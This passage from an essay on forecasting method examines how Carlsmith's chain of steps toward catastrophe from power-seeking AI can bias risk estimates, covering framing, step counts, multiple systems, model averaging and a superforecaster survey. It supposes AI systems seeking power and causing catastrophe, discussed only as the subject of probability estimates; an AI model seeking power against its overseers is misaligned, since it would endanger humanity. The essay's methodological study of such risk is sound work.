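The direction of any bias depends on how the analyst words the chain of steps. Carlsmith's steps are all things that must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objects that this framing may lead people to underestimate the risk, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Soares similarly thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right.

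Suppose someone has no idea and answers 50% to every question. If the questions cover six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, multiplying the answers gives a 1.6% risk. If they instead cover six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same answers give a 1.6% chance of survival and a 98.4% risk. The result also depends on the number of steps. One commenter observed that an analyst could keep adding conditions such as "the universe hasn't ended by then", and that ten of them at 99% each would lower the final estimate by about a tenth.

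Bates tested a shorter version with four steps, and the geometric pool hardly changed. Bates answered the complaint that the model itself was one-sided by saying that people who think there are many routes to catastrophe should publish their own model. The search for the essay had found only Carlsmith's chain and ten reviews with their own numbers. The request is reasonable, but the lack of a rival model isn't evidence that Carlsmith's is complete. Bates also acknowledged that the chain considers only one AGI. If ten systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%.

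Another commenter suggested building several models with different structures and averaging their results, weighted by plausibility. If a chain of steps like Carlsmith's implied a 5% risk and had 80% of the weight, and a model with many routes to catastrophe implied 50% and had the other 20%, the overall risk would be 14%.

Such estimates are still common. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog combined several probabilities into a single probability of extinction. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has answered the review at length. Readers can check such an estimate by also asking the author to estimate the overall risk directly.

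After the 21 superforecasters had answered the six questions, Good Judgment's survey asked them whether the product of their answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. A forecaster who notices a large difference can look for the step that caused it and correct either figure. The analyst can then pool the corrected totals, which avoids assuming that the steps are independent or weighting people differently at each one.
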